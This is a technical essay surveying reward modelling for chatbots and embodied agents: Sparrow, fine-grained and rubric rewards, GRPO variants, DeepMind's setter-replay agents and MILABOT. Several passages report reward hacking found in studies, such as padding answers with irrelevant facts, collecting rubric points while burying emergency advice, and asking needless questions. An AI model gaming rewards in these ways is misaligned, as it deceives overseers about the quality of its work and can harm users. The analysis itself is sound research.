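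A preference reward model learned to predict the raters' choices. To make it penalise off-topic replies, the researchers added a random reply from another dialogue to every comparison. The team working on the house similarly swapped utterances between episodes.

In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward for a reply was

R = P̃ + (1/n) Σ R̃ᵢ − βT − γI.

P is the preference score, Rᵢ is the estimated probability that the agent follows rule i, and n is the number of rules. T is the reply's length in tokens, and I is 1 if the reply has the wrong format and 0 otherwise. The constant β is small and γ is large. The tildes mark scores that the team normalised by subtracting a running average from each score and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, preference scores, which have no fixed range, could outweigh probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1.

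Averaging over many rules gives each one little weight. If n is 23 and a reply is one standard deviation worse than usual on "stay on topic", its reward falls by 1/23, or about 0.04. A rise of 0.05 standard deviations in the preference score more than offsets this. Raters also dislike off-topic replies when they compare them, which gives the agent somewhat more reason to stay on topic, but a high enough score elsewhere can still outweigh breaking any single rule.

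Sparrow was trained on a sum of its scores, but the team used a stricter formula, a product, to choose among finished replies. In its best version, Sparrow produced eight candidates for each turn, and the program multiplied a preference term by the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. If the probability for one of 23 rules drops from 1 to 0.01, the geometric mean falls by 18%, while an ordinary average would fall by 4%. A probability of zero would rule the reply out.

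### What the targeted questions achieved

To test whether specific questions work better than general ones, the researchers collected 1,078 dialogues. In about half of them, raters tried to make a chatbot break one particular rule about harm, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two raters then judged each dialogue against every rule. The researchers merged the answers on specific rules into a single verdict on whether the agent had broken any of them, and compared this with the raters' answers on harm in general. Agreement between raters was 0.53 for the merged verdict and 0.37 for the general question, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, like kappa.

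Training on specific rules also gave better predictions. Given one dialogue with a violation and one without, the rule reward model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, against 77% for a network trained only on whether the agent had broken any rule. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Some of this advantage may come from the networks' design. The rule reward model took the text of each rule as input and output yes or no, while the other network had a plain classification layer and was not given the rules. The test also covered only rules about harm, so it is indirect evidence about correctness and relevance.

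In Sparrow, pleasing raters did conflict with following rules. Training an agent on preferences alone made raters like its replies much more often, but the agent also broke more rules when people tried to make it do so. Training on both rewards and on hostile questions reduced the violations, and the final agent broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it break that rule.

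Glaese and colleagues also report that raters found 78% of Sparrow's answers both plausible and supported by the evidence it showed. This figure comes from 220 replies in which Sparrow showed evidence for a question that raters thought needed a factual answer. Raters counted an answer as supported if the excerpt convinced them that it was right. They didn't consult other sources, so an answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken web page would pass. The figure also leaves out replies without evidence. Sparrow showed evidence for 84% of the questions that needed it, so only about 66% of those questions received a plausible answer with supporting evidence.

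Some of Sparrow's researchers fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with it as a rough test of correctness. They rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true, and 63% fully true, compared with 44% fully true for the original chatbot without search. They deliberately ignored whether an answer dealt with the question, so a true but irrelevant answer such as "Three beds" would still have counted as true.

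### Separate reward models for parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. Their language model used several passages to answer an ambiguous factual question in a short paragraph. Paid workers marked the faulty words and labeled the kind of fault.

| Reward model | Text that it judges | Weight |
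|---|---|---|
| Relevance, including repetition and incoherence | Each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Each sentence | 0.5 |
| Completeness | The whole answer | 0.3 |

The relevance and factuality models give 1 for text without a fault and −1 for text with one, and the program multiplies these scores by the weights. Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The model's first sentence says that water takes longer to boil there, and it gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The next sentence says that water boils at a lower temperature there, and it gets 0.3 and 0.5. The whole answer gets another 0.3 for completeness. The separate rewards show where the mistake is, but they add up to 0.9, so an answer that starts with a false statement still has a positive total.

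Workers didn't have to check the truth of anything they had marked as irrelevant. This was a sensible way to save effort, but it means the factuality labels cover only text that workers had judged relevant.

For comparison, the same workers chose between whole answers, and the researchers trained another model on those preferences. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, the model trained on preferences made fewer factual errors than the model it started from, but more errors of relevance, repetition or coherence. The model trained on separate rewards made fewer errors of both kinds than the model trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest.

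The difference in overall quality was much less clear. Workers preferred the answer from separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the other answer in 24.5%. On 200 questions that is 61 wins against 49, which could easily happen by chance. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from separating correctness and relevance, because the new rewards were also attached to smaller pieces of text.

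It does show how strongly the weights affect the result. The researchers varied the weight on relevance and left the other two unchanged.

| Weight on relevance | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 110 |

The judgements in this table come from the reward models used in training, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A plausible cause of the conflict is that a model can raise its factual score by copying background from the passages, which is usually accurate but often doesn't answer the question. A higher weight on relevance discourages this padding, so the model answers more directly but makes more mistakes.

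Removing a reward model had larger effects. Without the relevance model, average length rose from 102 to 179 and only 25% of the parts were relevant, because the language model copied large amounts of text. Without the factuality model, the share of relevant parts rose from 52% to 72%, but the share of factual sentences fell from 83% to 64%.

Separate labels can also be useful without reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google dialogue model, had crowdworkers label replies 0 or 1 for being sensible, specific and interesting. A program could then use predictions of these labels to filter and rank candidate replies. Sensibleness alone was too easy to satisfy, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70%. Averaging the three labels gives such a reply about 0.33, but gives 0.67 to a specific, interesting reply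 that makes no sense. A filter keeps high scores on some qualities from making up for a low score on another, because it discards every reply that falls below a minimum on a given quality.

### True answers to the wrong question

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models that are weak by 2026 standards. Researchers have since built many reward models with several outputs, but an agent may still be able to hack the reward, which means earning a high score through some flaw in it instead of doing the task. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes models that score attributes such as correctness and verbosity separately, and notes that earlier work had not examined how these models relate to reward hacking.

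*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives a clear example of an answer that is true but irrelevant. The researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to make fewer false statements. In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for truth alone did not penalize this answer.

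The researchers therefore used

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where T is the number of factual claims in the answer and F is the number that an automatic check against web searches supports. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. They call B a relevance reward, although it covers the answer's general quality as well. In the table, a different and stronger language model made the comparisons in the last column.

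| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Truth | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Truth and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Truth and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

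Adding the relevance reward to the reward for truth lowered accuracy by less than two points and moved the model from worse than the original to better. This is good evidence that separate rewards still help. The need for them is clear because the model with the most accurate claims gave the answers the judge liked least.

The trade-off returns in the last row, even though the relevance reward has the same weight as before. When λ and μ are both 0.1, winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, while going from 20 supported claims to 65 adds about 0.11 (using natural logarithms). A long answer that loses the comparison therefore gets a higher reward than an equally accurate short answer that wins it. When λ is 0.01, the extra claims add only about 0.01. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results because they considered it too expensive, so both the gains and the losses depend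 on automatic judges.

### Checklists and compensation

Many recent projects divide quality much more finely. Developers write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a particular request, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, a simple check for the right answer is a rubric with a single criterion. When there are several criteria, developers usually take a weighted sum of the verdicts.

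*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how training on summed rubrics can affect medical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

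| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Summed, with a limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

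With summed criteria, the model learned to collect easy points. When a user wrote only that her baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text. The researchers could predict this from the reward before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

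The table suggests better weights wouldn't have been enough. The one alternative weighting didn't help, and cutting the length helped very little. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and asking the judge for one score on the whole list recovered nearly 40%.

Grouping correctness and relevance into one reward that requires both helps because an agent then gains little from making mostly false answers more relevant. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p and, independently, relevant with probability q. If the reward is the average of the two labels, its expected value is (p + q)/2, so raising q by 0.1 always adds 0.05. If the answer has to pass on both, the expected reward is pq, and raising q by 0.1 adds 0.1 × p. That is 0.01 for an agent that is correct 10% of the time and 0.09 for one that is correct 90% of the time.

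The same strictness makes learning harder at the start. If p and q are both 0.1, only one answer in a hundred earns a reward. In the medical experiment, the researchers also tried merging all the criteria into one group. In about two thirds of cases, all the model's answers to a request then got the same reward, so it had nothing to learn from them.

The evidence against summing criteria has limits. Every trained version in the table scored below the untrained model on appropriateness, including those with grouped criteria. In science, grouping the original criteria helped only a little, and on writing tasks the model trained on a sum improved by 16 points. A language model did all the judging, even on the doctors' criteria, and the test covered only single replies, with no clarifying questions. Medical rubrics also give an agent many easy points, such as for a reminder to drink water, which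 wouldn't earn a point from a rater who judges only correctness and relevance. I expect a smaller loss from adding those two labels together, though Chen and colleagues' results suggest there would still be some.

### Other ways to combine the scores

*GDPO* (2026) keeps the criteria separate for longer during training to address a problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a common method that samples several replies to one request and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. Suppose one reply fails on both correctness and relevance and another passes on both, so their totals are 0 and 2. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −1 and 1. If the better reply had passed on only one criterion, the totals would be 0 and 1, but the results would still be −1 and 1. GRPO therefore reinforces the better reply equally whether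 it passes on one criterion or both.

GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds them, and then rescales the totals across all the requests in a batch. Before that rescaling, the complete success gets 2 and the half success gets 1. This preserves more of the information in the labels, but it doesn't determine which quality matters more. If a group contains only "Three beds" and "No", each reply gets 1 for one quality and −1 for the other, so both total 0.

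The weights can also change during training, and *Focal Reward* (2026) reviews methods that do this. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead train on one group of criteria at a time and use the model's performance to choose the next group. They report better results than weighted sums on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with models of four sizes. That is encouraging, but a higher total on a checklist can't rule out that the model has traded away something important. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which measured coverage on the same benchmark, the score rose while the answers became less appropriate.

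Even if separate labels for correctness and relevance were multiplied, an agent like the one in the house would still have a reason to ask needless questions. If raters mark a turn incorrect only when they see a false statement, as with Sparrow's rule about plausibility, any relevant question passes on both labels and earns a reward of 1, while a relevant answer that the agent is 95% sure of has an expected reward of 0.95.

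## What did agents trained on these rewards learn to do?

To learn from the reward, DeepMind's agents had to practise with somebody giving them instructions. Using live people for this is difficult, because most reinforcement learning algorithms need a great deal of practice and can be unstable. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the team therefore mostly used recordings of human setters, a method it called setter-replay.

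### Practice with a recorded setter

For each practice session, a program picks a recorded episode and restores the rooms and objects to their original arrangement. It then replays everything the human setter did, including the messages she typed. The agent plays the solver and can act differently from the original solver. The reward model evaluates the new session from the agent's viewpoint, and the agent receives each change in utility as its reward.

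Practising with a recording of the setter works well for an instruction like "Put the ball in the box", because she has nothing left to do once she has typed it. It is less useful for learning to hand her something, because her virtual robot follows its recorded path even if the agent is waiting elsewhere with the object. Her next instruction also arrives at the recorded time, whether or not the agent has finished the previous one.

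Replaying the setter's recorded messages affects clarifying questions most. Suppose the agent asks "The white or the red one?" If the original solver picked up a ball without asking, the recorded setter never mentions the colour, and the agent has to guess. If the original solver did ask, "The red one" appears at the recorded time, even if the agent has said nothing. The agent reads the same messages whether it asks or not, so it can't learn from practice that asking gets information. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance q of a useful reply to its question is zero.

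Raters gave relevant questions positive marks, so the agent can earn a reward for asking them. Reinforcement learning could make the agent ask more questions that look relevant, but the agent couldn't learn from it which questions were worth the setter's time.

Only the imitation part of training, which used recordings of two people, contained questions with real answers. The imitation agent already asked clarifying questions, although *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) doesn't report how often. The agent trained with rewards started as a copy of such an agent, so any skill it had at asking questions may well have come from imitation.

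### How strongly could the reward change speech?

The agent continued to learn by imitation during reinforcement learning. Half of every training batch came from practice sessions, and the other half came from recordings of two people, which the agent imitated. Training used a weighted sum of the two objectives, with separate weights for movement and language.

| | Movement | Language |
|---|---|---|
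| Weight on imitation | 1 | 5 |
| Weight on reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement relative to imitation | 0.5 | 0.02 |

For language, the weight on reinforcement learning was a fifth of the weight for movement, and relative to imitation it was 25 times smaller. These ratios show that the team relied mainly on human examples for the agent's speech. They don't measure influence exactly, since the terms in the sum differ in size and a solver moves far more often than it speaks. The paper doesn't explain the choice or report results with other weights. One possible reason is that an agent may find odd phrases that the reward model scores highly by mistake, and weighting imitation heavily makes this less likely.

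The team also added a penalty for speaking at different times from the imitation agent. At each step, the agent first decides whether to say anything, and the penalty is 0.001 times

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where π is the agent's current policy, π₀ is the imitation agent's policy, and the sum runs over the two options, speaking and staying silent. If the two policies agree, the penalty is zero. If the imitation agent would speak with a probability of 1% and the trained agent with 10%, KL is about 0.14.

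According to the team, the timing of speech was the only part of the policy that needed such a penalty. The team doesn't describe what went wrong without one, but given the raters' rule, an agent might have collected rewards by talking constantly or avoided negative marks by keeping quiet.

The penalty is mild. Over 100 steps, or about 27 seconds, the more talkative agent in this example would lose roughly 0.014, while a single question that raised utility by 1.2 would add 0.12 to the reward after applying the language weight of 0.1. The penalty can keep the timing from drifting when extra remarks earn no reward, but it would do little to stop needless questions that the reward model scores highly.

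### A setter that can reply

A setter that reacts to the agent would solve the problem of unanswered questions. The project had trained such setters before. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, one agent played both setter and solver, and raters counted a session as a joint success only if the agent succeeded in both roles.

In 2022 the team tried learned setters for reinforcement learning. It first trained a setter to imitate people who gave instructions and asked questions, then stopped training the setter and let a solver practise with it. This setter can invent new requests and can in principle reply "The red one" when the solver asks which one it means.

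Agents that practised with a learned setter, which gives the instructions, did as well in live sessions with people as agents that practised with recordings. They did significantly worse on recorded situations that contained deliberately difficult requests. The team suspected that the difficulty of the requests caused this gap, so it tested both kinds of agent on an older, easier set of situations, where they did equally well. This may be because a setter trained by imitation mostly gives common instructions, so its partner gets too little practice with awkward ones. The team stresses that a useful setter's instructions have to be coherent, possible to carry out, and diverse.

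For clarifying questions to be useful, the setter must also have something specific in mind. In the 2020 experiments, an agent that couldn't see succeeded in about 18% of attempts as a setter but only about 2% as a solver. The researchers explain that a setter can often give a valid instruction without looking at the room. In a room with two balls, a learned setter might likewise say "Put the ball in the box" without meaning either one. If the solver asks which ball, the setter may give a sensible reply, but the solver gains nothing by asking because either ball would have been acceptable before it asked.

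In the trials with learned setters, the team compared the agents' overall success but didn't report how often either agent asked clarifying questions or how it used the answers. The trials therefore don't show whether practice with a responsive partner improved those questions. The team called the work a first exploration. DeepMind (2025) describes a later agent, SIMA 2, as able to converse with users and improve itself over time.

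### Three tests of the trained agent

The agent's reward per episode rose throughout training and was similar on episodes kept out of training, so the agent hadn't just memorised the training episodes. But an agent that exploited a flaw in the reward model would also get these results, because the flaw would affect new episodes too. The team therefore needed tests that scored the agent without using the reward model.

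| Test | Source of the request | Judge | Can the agent get a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tasks | A program | A program | No |
| Standardised Test Suite | A recorded setter | Raters who watch afterwards | No |
| Live sessions | A person | The same person | Yes |

The agent trained with the reward model did better than the imitation agent on all six scripted tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. On the task of placing objects, imitation stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 training updates, while adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. This is strong evidence that the agent learned something from the rewards, because a program judged success, so the agent couldn't improve its score by pleasing raters.

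The Standardised Test Suite (STS) contained 162 recorded situations with deliberately difficult requests, such as one setter's "Place the object which is used to dry next to sitting object". Each agent continued every situation ten times, making 1,620 attempts per agent. The agent trained with rewards succeeded significantly more often than the imitation agent and took less time. It also did better than an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters (165 million against 71 million), so doubling the size of the network would not have been enough to produce the same improvement.

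In the live sessions, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions or questions in five minutes and judged whether it had succeeded at each. It succeeded 89% of the time overall, significantly more often than the imitation agent. The paper describes this as 92% of the human rate in one place and 93% in another, which may be roundings of the same number. These figures imply that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time, so the agent failed roughly three times as often as a person. Its success rate was still a large improvement on that of the 2021 imitation agent, which had reached about three quarters of the human rate in a different set of sessions.

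DeepMind reports that the agents also did things the researchers hadn't planned, such as building a row of objects in two alternating colours and fetching an object similar to one the user was holding. These examples show how varied the requests were, but they aren't measurements.

None of the three tests compares marking episodes with using the same labour another way. The reward model learned from marked episodes, many of them sessions with agents, while the imitation agent learned only from recordings of two people. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had found that imitation agents improved with more data, so paying people to play more episodes as solvers might have closed some of the gap. The larger imitation agent controls for network size but not for the amount of human work.

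### How far can we trust the recorded tests?

The STS is attractive partly because it is efficient. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, it let the team test 5.5 times as many agents a month as live sessions did, with a quarter fewer raters. The original suite had ten situations in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions, and the team made sure every category included both easy and hard ones.

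The main reason to trust the suite is its rank correlation of 0.81 with live sessions, against 0.64 for scripted tasks. But the p-values the team published for its other measures are consistent with a sample of only about 19 agents. If the suite's correlation came from the same agents, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.9. The suite clearly predicts live results, but the evidence that it predicts them better than scripted tasks do is weaker than the two correlations suggest.

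The team also measured the correlation on the original suite, which used situations from ordinary play between two people, and with agents trained by imitation. The newer suite of 162 situations was deliberately harder, and the team also used it to rank agents trained by reinforcement learning. These differences can matter. In the trial with learned setters, two agents did equally well in live sessions, but one ranked clearly above the other on the harder suite. The harder suite is useful for testing how agents cope with awkward requests, but a better score on it doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary users will notice a difference.

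Neither version tests two-way dialogue, because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over. Until then, the program makes the agent repeat the original solver's actions. The team could have kept replaying the setter's actions too, but they would seldom have made sense once the agent did something new.

The team suggests two ways around this. One is to split a recorded conversation into several tests, each checking whether the agent's next utterance suits the dialogue so far. The researchers doubt that this would be realistic, because the agent's own earlier remarks would have taken a real conversation in a different direction. The other is to let a learned setter respond, but the test would then depend on the quality of the setter, which was still uncertain.

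Of the three tests, only the live sessions could have shown a benefit from asking clarifying questions. The team reports success rates for those sessions, but not how many clarifying questions the agent asked or how often it succeeded after asking them. The results therefore don't show whether reinforcement learning made the agent better or worse at asking, or made no difference.

### Why did speech improve less than movement?

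Plain answers are easier to test than clarifying questions, and the agents improved at them. In live sessions, the agent trained with rewards followed instructions and answered questions better than the imitation agent but worse than people. The team reports "significantly larger" gains on movement tasks than on tasks that require speech, but doesn't give separate success rates in the text.

The gap also appeared when the team trained agents of four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters, and tested them on naming an object's colour and on placing objects. Reinforcement learning helped at every size, but it helped more with following instructions.

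One possible explanation is that the rewards for language had a small weight, so they had less influence on what the agent said. But the team reports no experiment with a larger weight, and it may have chosen the small one because a larger one had made the agent's speech worse.

Guessing is another possibility. In the original STS, an agent without vision did reasonably well on questions but failed almost completely at following instructions. The team attributes this to questions with few possible answers and to the agent's knowledge of which answers are common. Guessing can hide real progress. If an agent knows the answer with probability k and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, its success rate is

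k + (1 − k)g.

For a yes-or-no question, g is about 0.5, so if k rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the success rate rises only 10 points, from 80% to 90%. For placing a ball in a box, g is close to zero, so the same 20-point gain in what the agent knows would raise the success rate by almost 20 points.

This could matter a lot in live sessions. Five of the ten kinds of question that the team prompted setters to ask an agent have only two or three possible answers, such as yes or no, or larger, smaller or the same size. It should matter less in the harder suite, where only 8 of the 41 questions are of this type.

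| What the question asks for | Questions in the harder suite |
|---|---|
| Where something is | 11 |
| How many there are | 10 |
| A choice between two or three answers | 8 |
| A colour | 6 |
| Names of objects, or what the agent notices | 6 |

Guessing is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the gap also appeared on the scripted colour task. With ten equally common colours, a guess would be right only one time in ten, so guessing would hide little of the improvement. However, if the task's program still rejected valid answers such as "sky blue", the task would have understated what the agents learned.

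There is only poor evidence for a third possible explanation, that the imitation agent was already so good at answering questions that it had little left to learn. In the 2021 tests, it was best at going to places and lifting things, and worse at tasks that needed speech, such as counting. The language part of its training had also begun to overfit, meaning that the agent was memorising recordings instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. If people still did better than the rewarded agent at answering questions, there was room for improvement. A strong start might explain small gains on the easiest questions, but not on counting.

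The paper reports the gap between speech and movement but doesn't test any of these explanations. The effect of guessing has the best support because the team observed it directly, though on a different agent and suite.

Another explanation, which the team doesn't discuss, is that imitation leaves less for reinforcement learning to correct when the task is a one-word answer. To put a ball in a box, an agent makes hundreds of small movements, and one bad grasp can put it in a situation that no human player recorded. With practice, it learns to grasp more reliably and to recover. An answer such as "Two" is over at once. If it is wrong, the agent learns from the reward only that "Two" was wrong, while it could have learned the right number from a human recording. This would also explain why the team's movement results were so much better even though both kinds of task used the same reward model.

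Setter-replay probably didn't cause the smaller gains on plain questions. An agent can count chairs and answer without further help from the setter, so a recording gives it nearly the same practice as a live setter would.

### Labelling the improved agent

As an agent trains, its behaviour changes, and its reward model may have to score behaviour that raters never saw. For example, an agent that has learned to stack three blocks will make new kinds of mistake with the fourth. The DeepMind team calls reward models "local" because they are useful for behaviour close to what people have marked. Raters therefore have to mark more episodes as the agent changes.

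The team tried this on one task, building towers. People first asked the imitation agent to build towers of various objects in various places, which produced 55,000 episodes. Raters marked these episodes, and the team trained a reward model on the marks and used it to train a new agent. People then gave the new agent similar requests in another 66,000 episodes. The team added the marks on these episodes to the first set, trained the reward model again and used it to train a second agent. In both rounds, the reward model and the agent started from the original imitation agent's parameters. The team then tested all the agents on recorded tower-building situations it had set aside, and DeepMind published the success rates.

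| Who built the tower | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 28% |
| Agent after the first round | 57% |
| Agent after the second round | 72% |
| People | 61% |

The first round doubled the success rate, and the second took the agent past the average person. This is the clearest case of rewards making an agent better than the people it first imitated. The comparison is with average players, who managed about 73% on the original suite, while experts could achieve close to 100%. Raters also reject some successful attempts, so some of the failures recorded for humans may be rating errors.

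The experiment doesn't show why the second round helped. The second reward model learned from marks on 121,000 episodes, more than twice as many as the first. Some of the improvement may have come from having more data rather than from data on the improved agent. To separate the two, the team could have collected another 66,000 episodes with the original imitation agent and compared the results.

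At five minutes each, the episodes for this single skill add up to about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the raters' time. By contrast, Abramson and colleagues found in 2021 that an imitation agent needed only about one hour of demonstrations to learn the command "to clear" a surface. Clearing a table is much easier than stacking objects into towers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests saving repeated labelling for tasks that people often fail themselves, where imitation is less useful.

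Later work on the same house casts some doubt on how quickly old labels lose their value. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks trained to predict raters' verdicts on the STS's movement tasks. One was designed for the suite. The other was Flamingo, which had already learned from large amounts of images and text before it was trained on the same verdicts. The table gives their balanced accuracy; people scored about 88%.

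| What the network judged | Purpose-built network | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes like those in training | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents on familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents on new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Both networks judged new agents well when the tasks were familiar, but on new tasks the purpose-built network did no better than guessing. In the tower experiment the task stayed the same and only the agent changed, which looks like the easier case. However, Du and colleagues used their networks in the house only to judge agents, not to train them. An agent trained on a network's verdicts is rewarded for finding behaviour that the network wrongly approves, so its reward model may become inaccurate sooner.

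Du and colleagues left out tasks that require spoken answers, and the evidence for repeated labelling is also limited to movement. The DeepMind team mentions preliminary experiments on a question-answering task called "Name objects", but the sentence introducing them is incomplete and gives no result.

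## Do labels on single turns teach an agent to plan a conversation?

Suppose a setter asks for the red ball, which is at the bottom of a box of toys. The agent has to lift out a teddy bear first, but a rater may mark this as a mistake because the setter asked for a ball. If many raters do the same, the agent learns to leave the bear alone and never reaches the ball.

DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises this objection to its own method at the end. Raters may concentrate on what they can easily judge on the spot. If they misjudge the intermediate steps, the agent becomes short-sighted and may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a setback, even when the setter's request requires it. The paper suggests collecting judgements of long interactions instead, but an agent would then receive rewards much less often.

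Labels on single turns can miss how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. A rater may prefer a teacher who starts explaining right away to one who first asks a pupil how she likes to learn. Under DeepMind's rule, raters don't mark down relevant questions, but they give any two correct and relevant replies the same mark, even if one leads to a much better conversation.

### Adding up the scores

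Raters may not need to foresee where a conversation is going, because reinforcement learning maximises the total reward and not just the next one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find her a hotel. The chatbot can guess by naming a popular one, which a rater scores 2. That hotel is too expensive for her, and the chatbot's second guess scores 1. Alternatively, the chatbot can first ask about her budget. The rater scores this turn only 1 because the user still has no hotel, but the chatbot can then name one that suits her, which scores 3. With a discount factor of γ, guessing is worth 2 + γ and asking is worth 1 + 3γ, so asking is better when γ is above 0.5.

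| | First score | Second score | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 2 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Ask | 1 | 3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The agent learns to ask a question when the discount factor is 0.9 and to guess when it is 0.2. At 0.5, asking and guessing have equal value. The rater gave the question a low score in both cases, so the agent's foresight comes entirely from the algorithm.

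This reply to the objection works only if the discount factor is high enough. In DeepMind's house, a reward ten seconds away counted for about 22% of its full value, so if the second turn came ten seconds after the first, an agent with these scores would guess.

Binary labels make it harder for a later turn to compensate. Suppose the reward is 1 for a positive mark and −1 for a negative one, and raters mark the question negative and the guess positive. Asking then starts two points behind. A later turn can recover at most two points, before discounting, by changing from negative to positive. If asking improves the next n turns in this way, it is the better choice only when

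γ + γ² + … + γⁿ > 1.

One improved turn is never enough if γ is below 1, and no number of them is enough if γ is 0.5 or less.

The later scores also have to reflect the benefit of the earlier turn. After the expensive hotel, the user might say "cheaper, please", and the chatbot might name a cheaper one. A rater who judges only that exchange could give the second reply a 3 as well. Guessing would then be worth 2 + 3γ and asking 1 + 3γ, so the agent would guess at any discount factor.

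### MILABOT

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to plan conversations using scores for single replies. The chatbot, MILABOT, was the University of Montreal's entry in a competition to build conversational programs for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. It contained 22 smaller programs that could each propose a reply, and another program chose among them.

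The team paid online workers to score candidate replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent), and collected 199,678 scores. The workers saw at most the last four utterances of a dialogue. They judged only how appropriate each reply was overall, because the team expected poor agreement on narrower questions such as whether a reply was on topic.

The workers often gave high scores to generic replies. "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" is an acceptable response to almost anything, but a chatbot that keeps saying it is tiresome. As the objection predicts, scores that were defensible for single turns together encouraged a dull conversation. The researchers therefore changed every 5 to a 4 for the four programs that produced most of these replies, and took a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words. This correction was crude, since it also lowered the scores of excellent generic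 replies.

A network then learned to predict the scores. The simplest version of MILABOT gave the reply with the highest predicted score, without considering what might follow. Another version used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each possible action. It practised in a simulation. Networks predicted what kind of message the user would send next, such as an annoyed question or a neutral request, and a program then drew a recorded dialogue ending with a message of that kind. The reward was the predicted score, shifted to run from −2 to 2. The researchers tried discount factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so a reward two turns away counted at most a quarter as much as an immediate one.

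The team also tried learning from the users, who could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. They trained a reward model on 4,340 rated conversations to predict the final rating from a single turn and its context. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real ratings. Another version divided each user's rating equally among the chatbot's turns, except that a turn earned nothing if the user's next message was negative. Alexa users then rated each version.

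| How MILABOT chose its reply | Average user rating |
|---|---|
| Fixed preference for two of the programs | 2.86 |
| Highest predicted worker score | 2.80 |
| Q-learning on predicted worker scores | 3.15 |
| Highest value after training on the learned reward | 2.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on users' ratings | 2.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | 2.84 |

About 200 users rated each version, which gives each average a margin of error of about 0.2. The second and third rows are the most informative to compare, because both versions learned from the same workers' scores. Their choices averaged 2.63 and 2.64 on a separate set of scored replies, but users rated the Q-learning version 0.35 higher, as we would expect if it had learned to plan.

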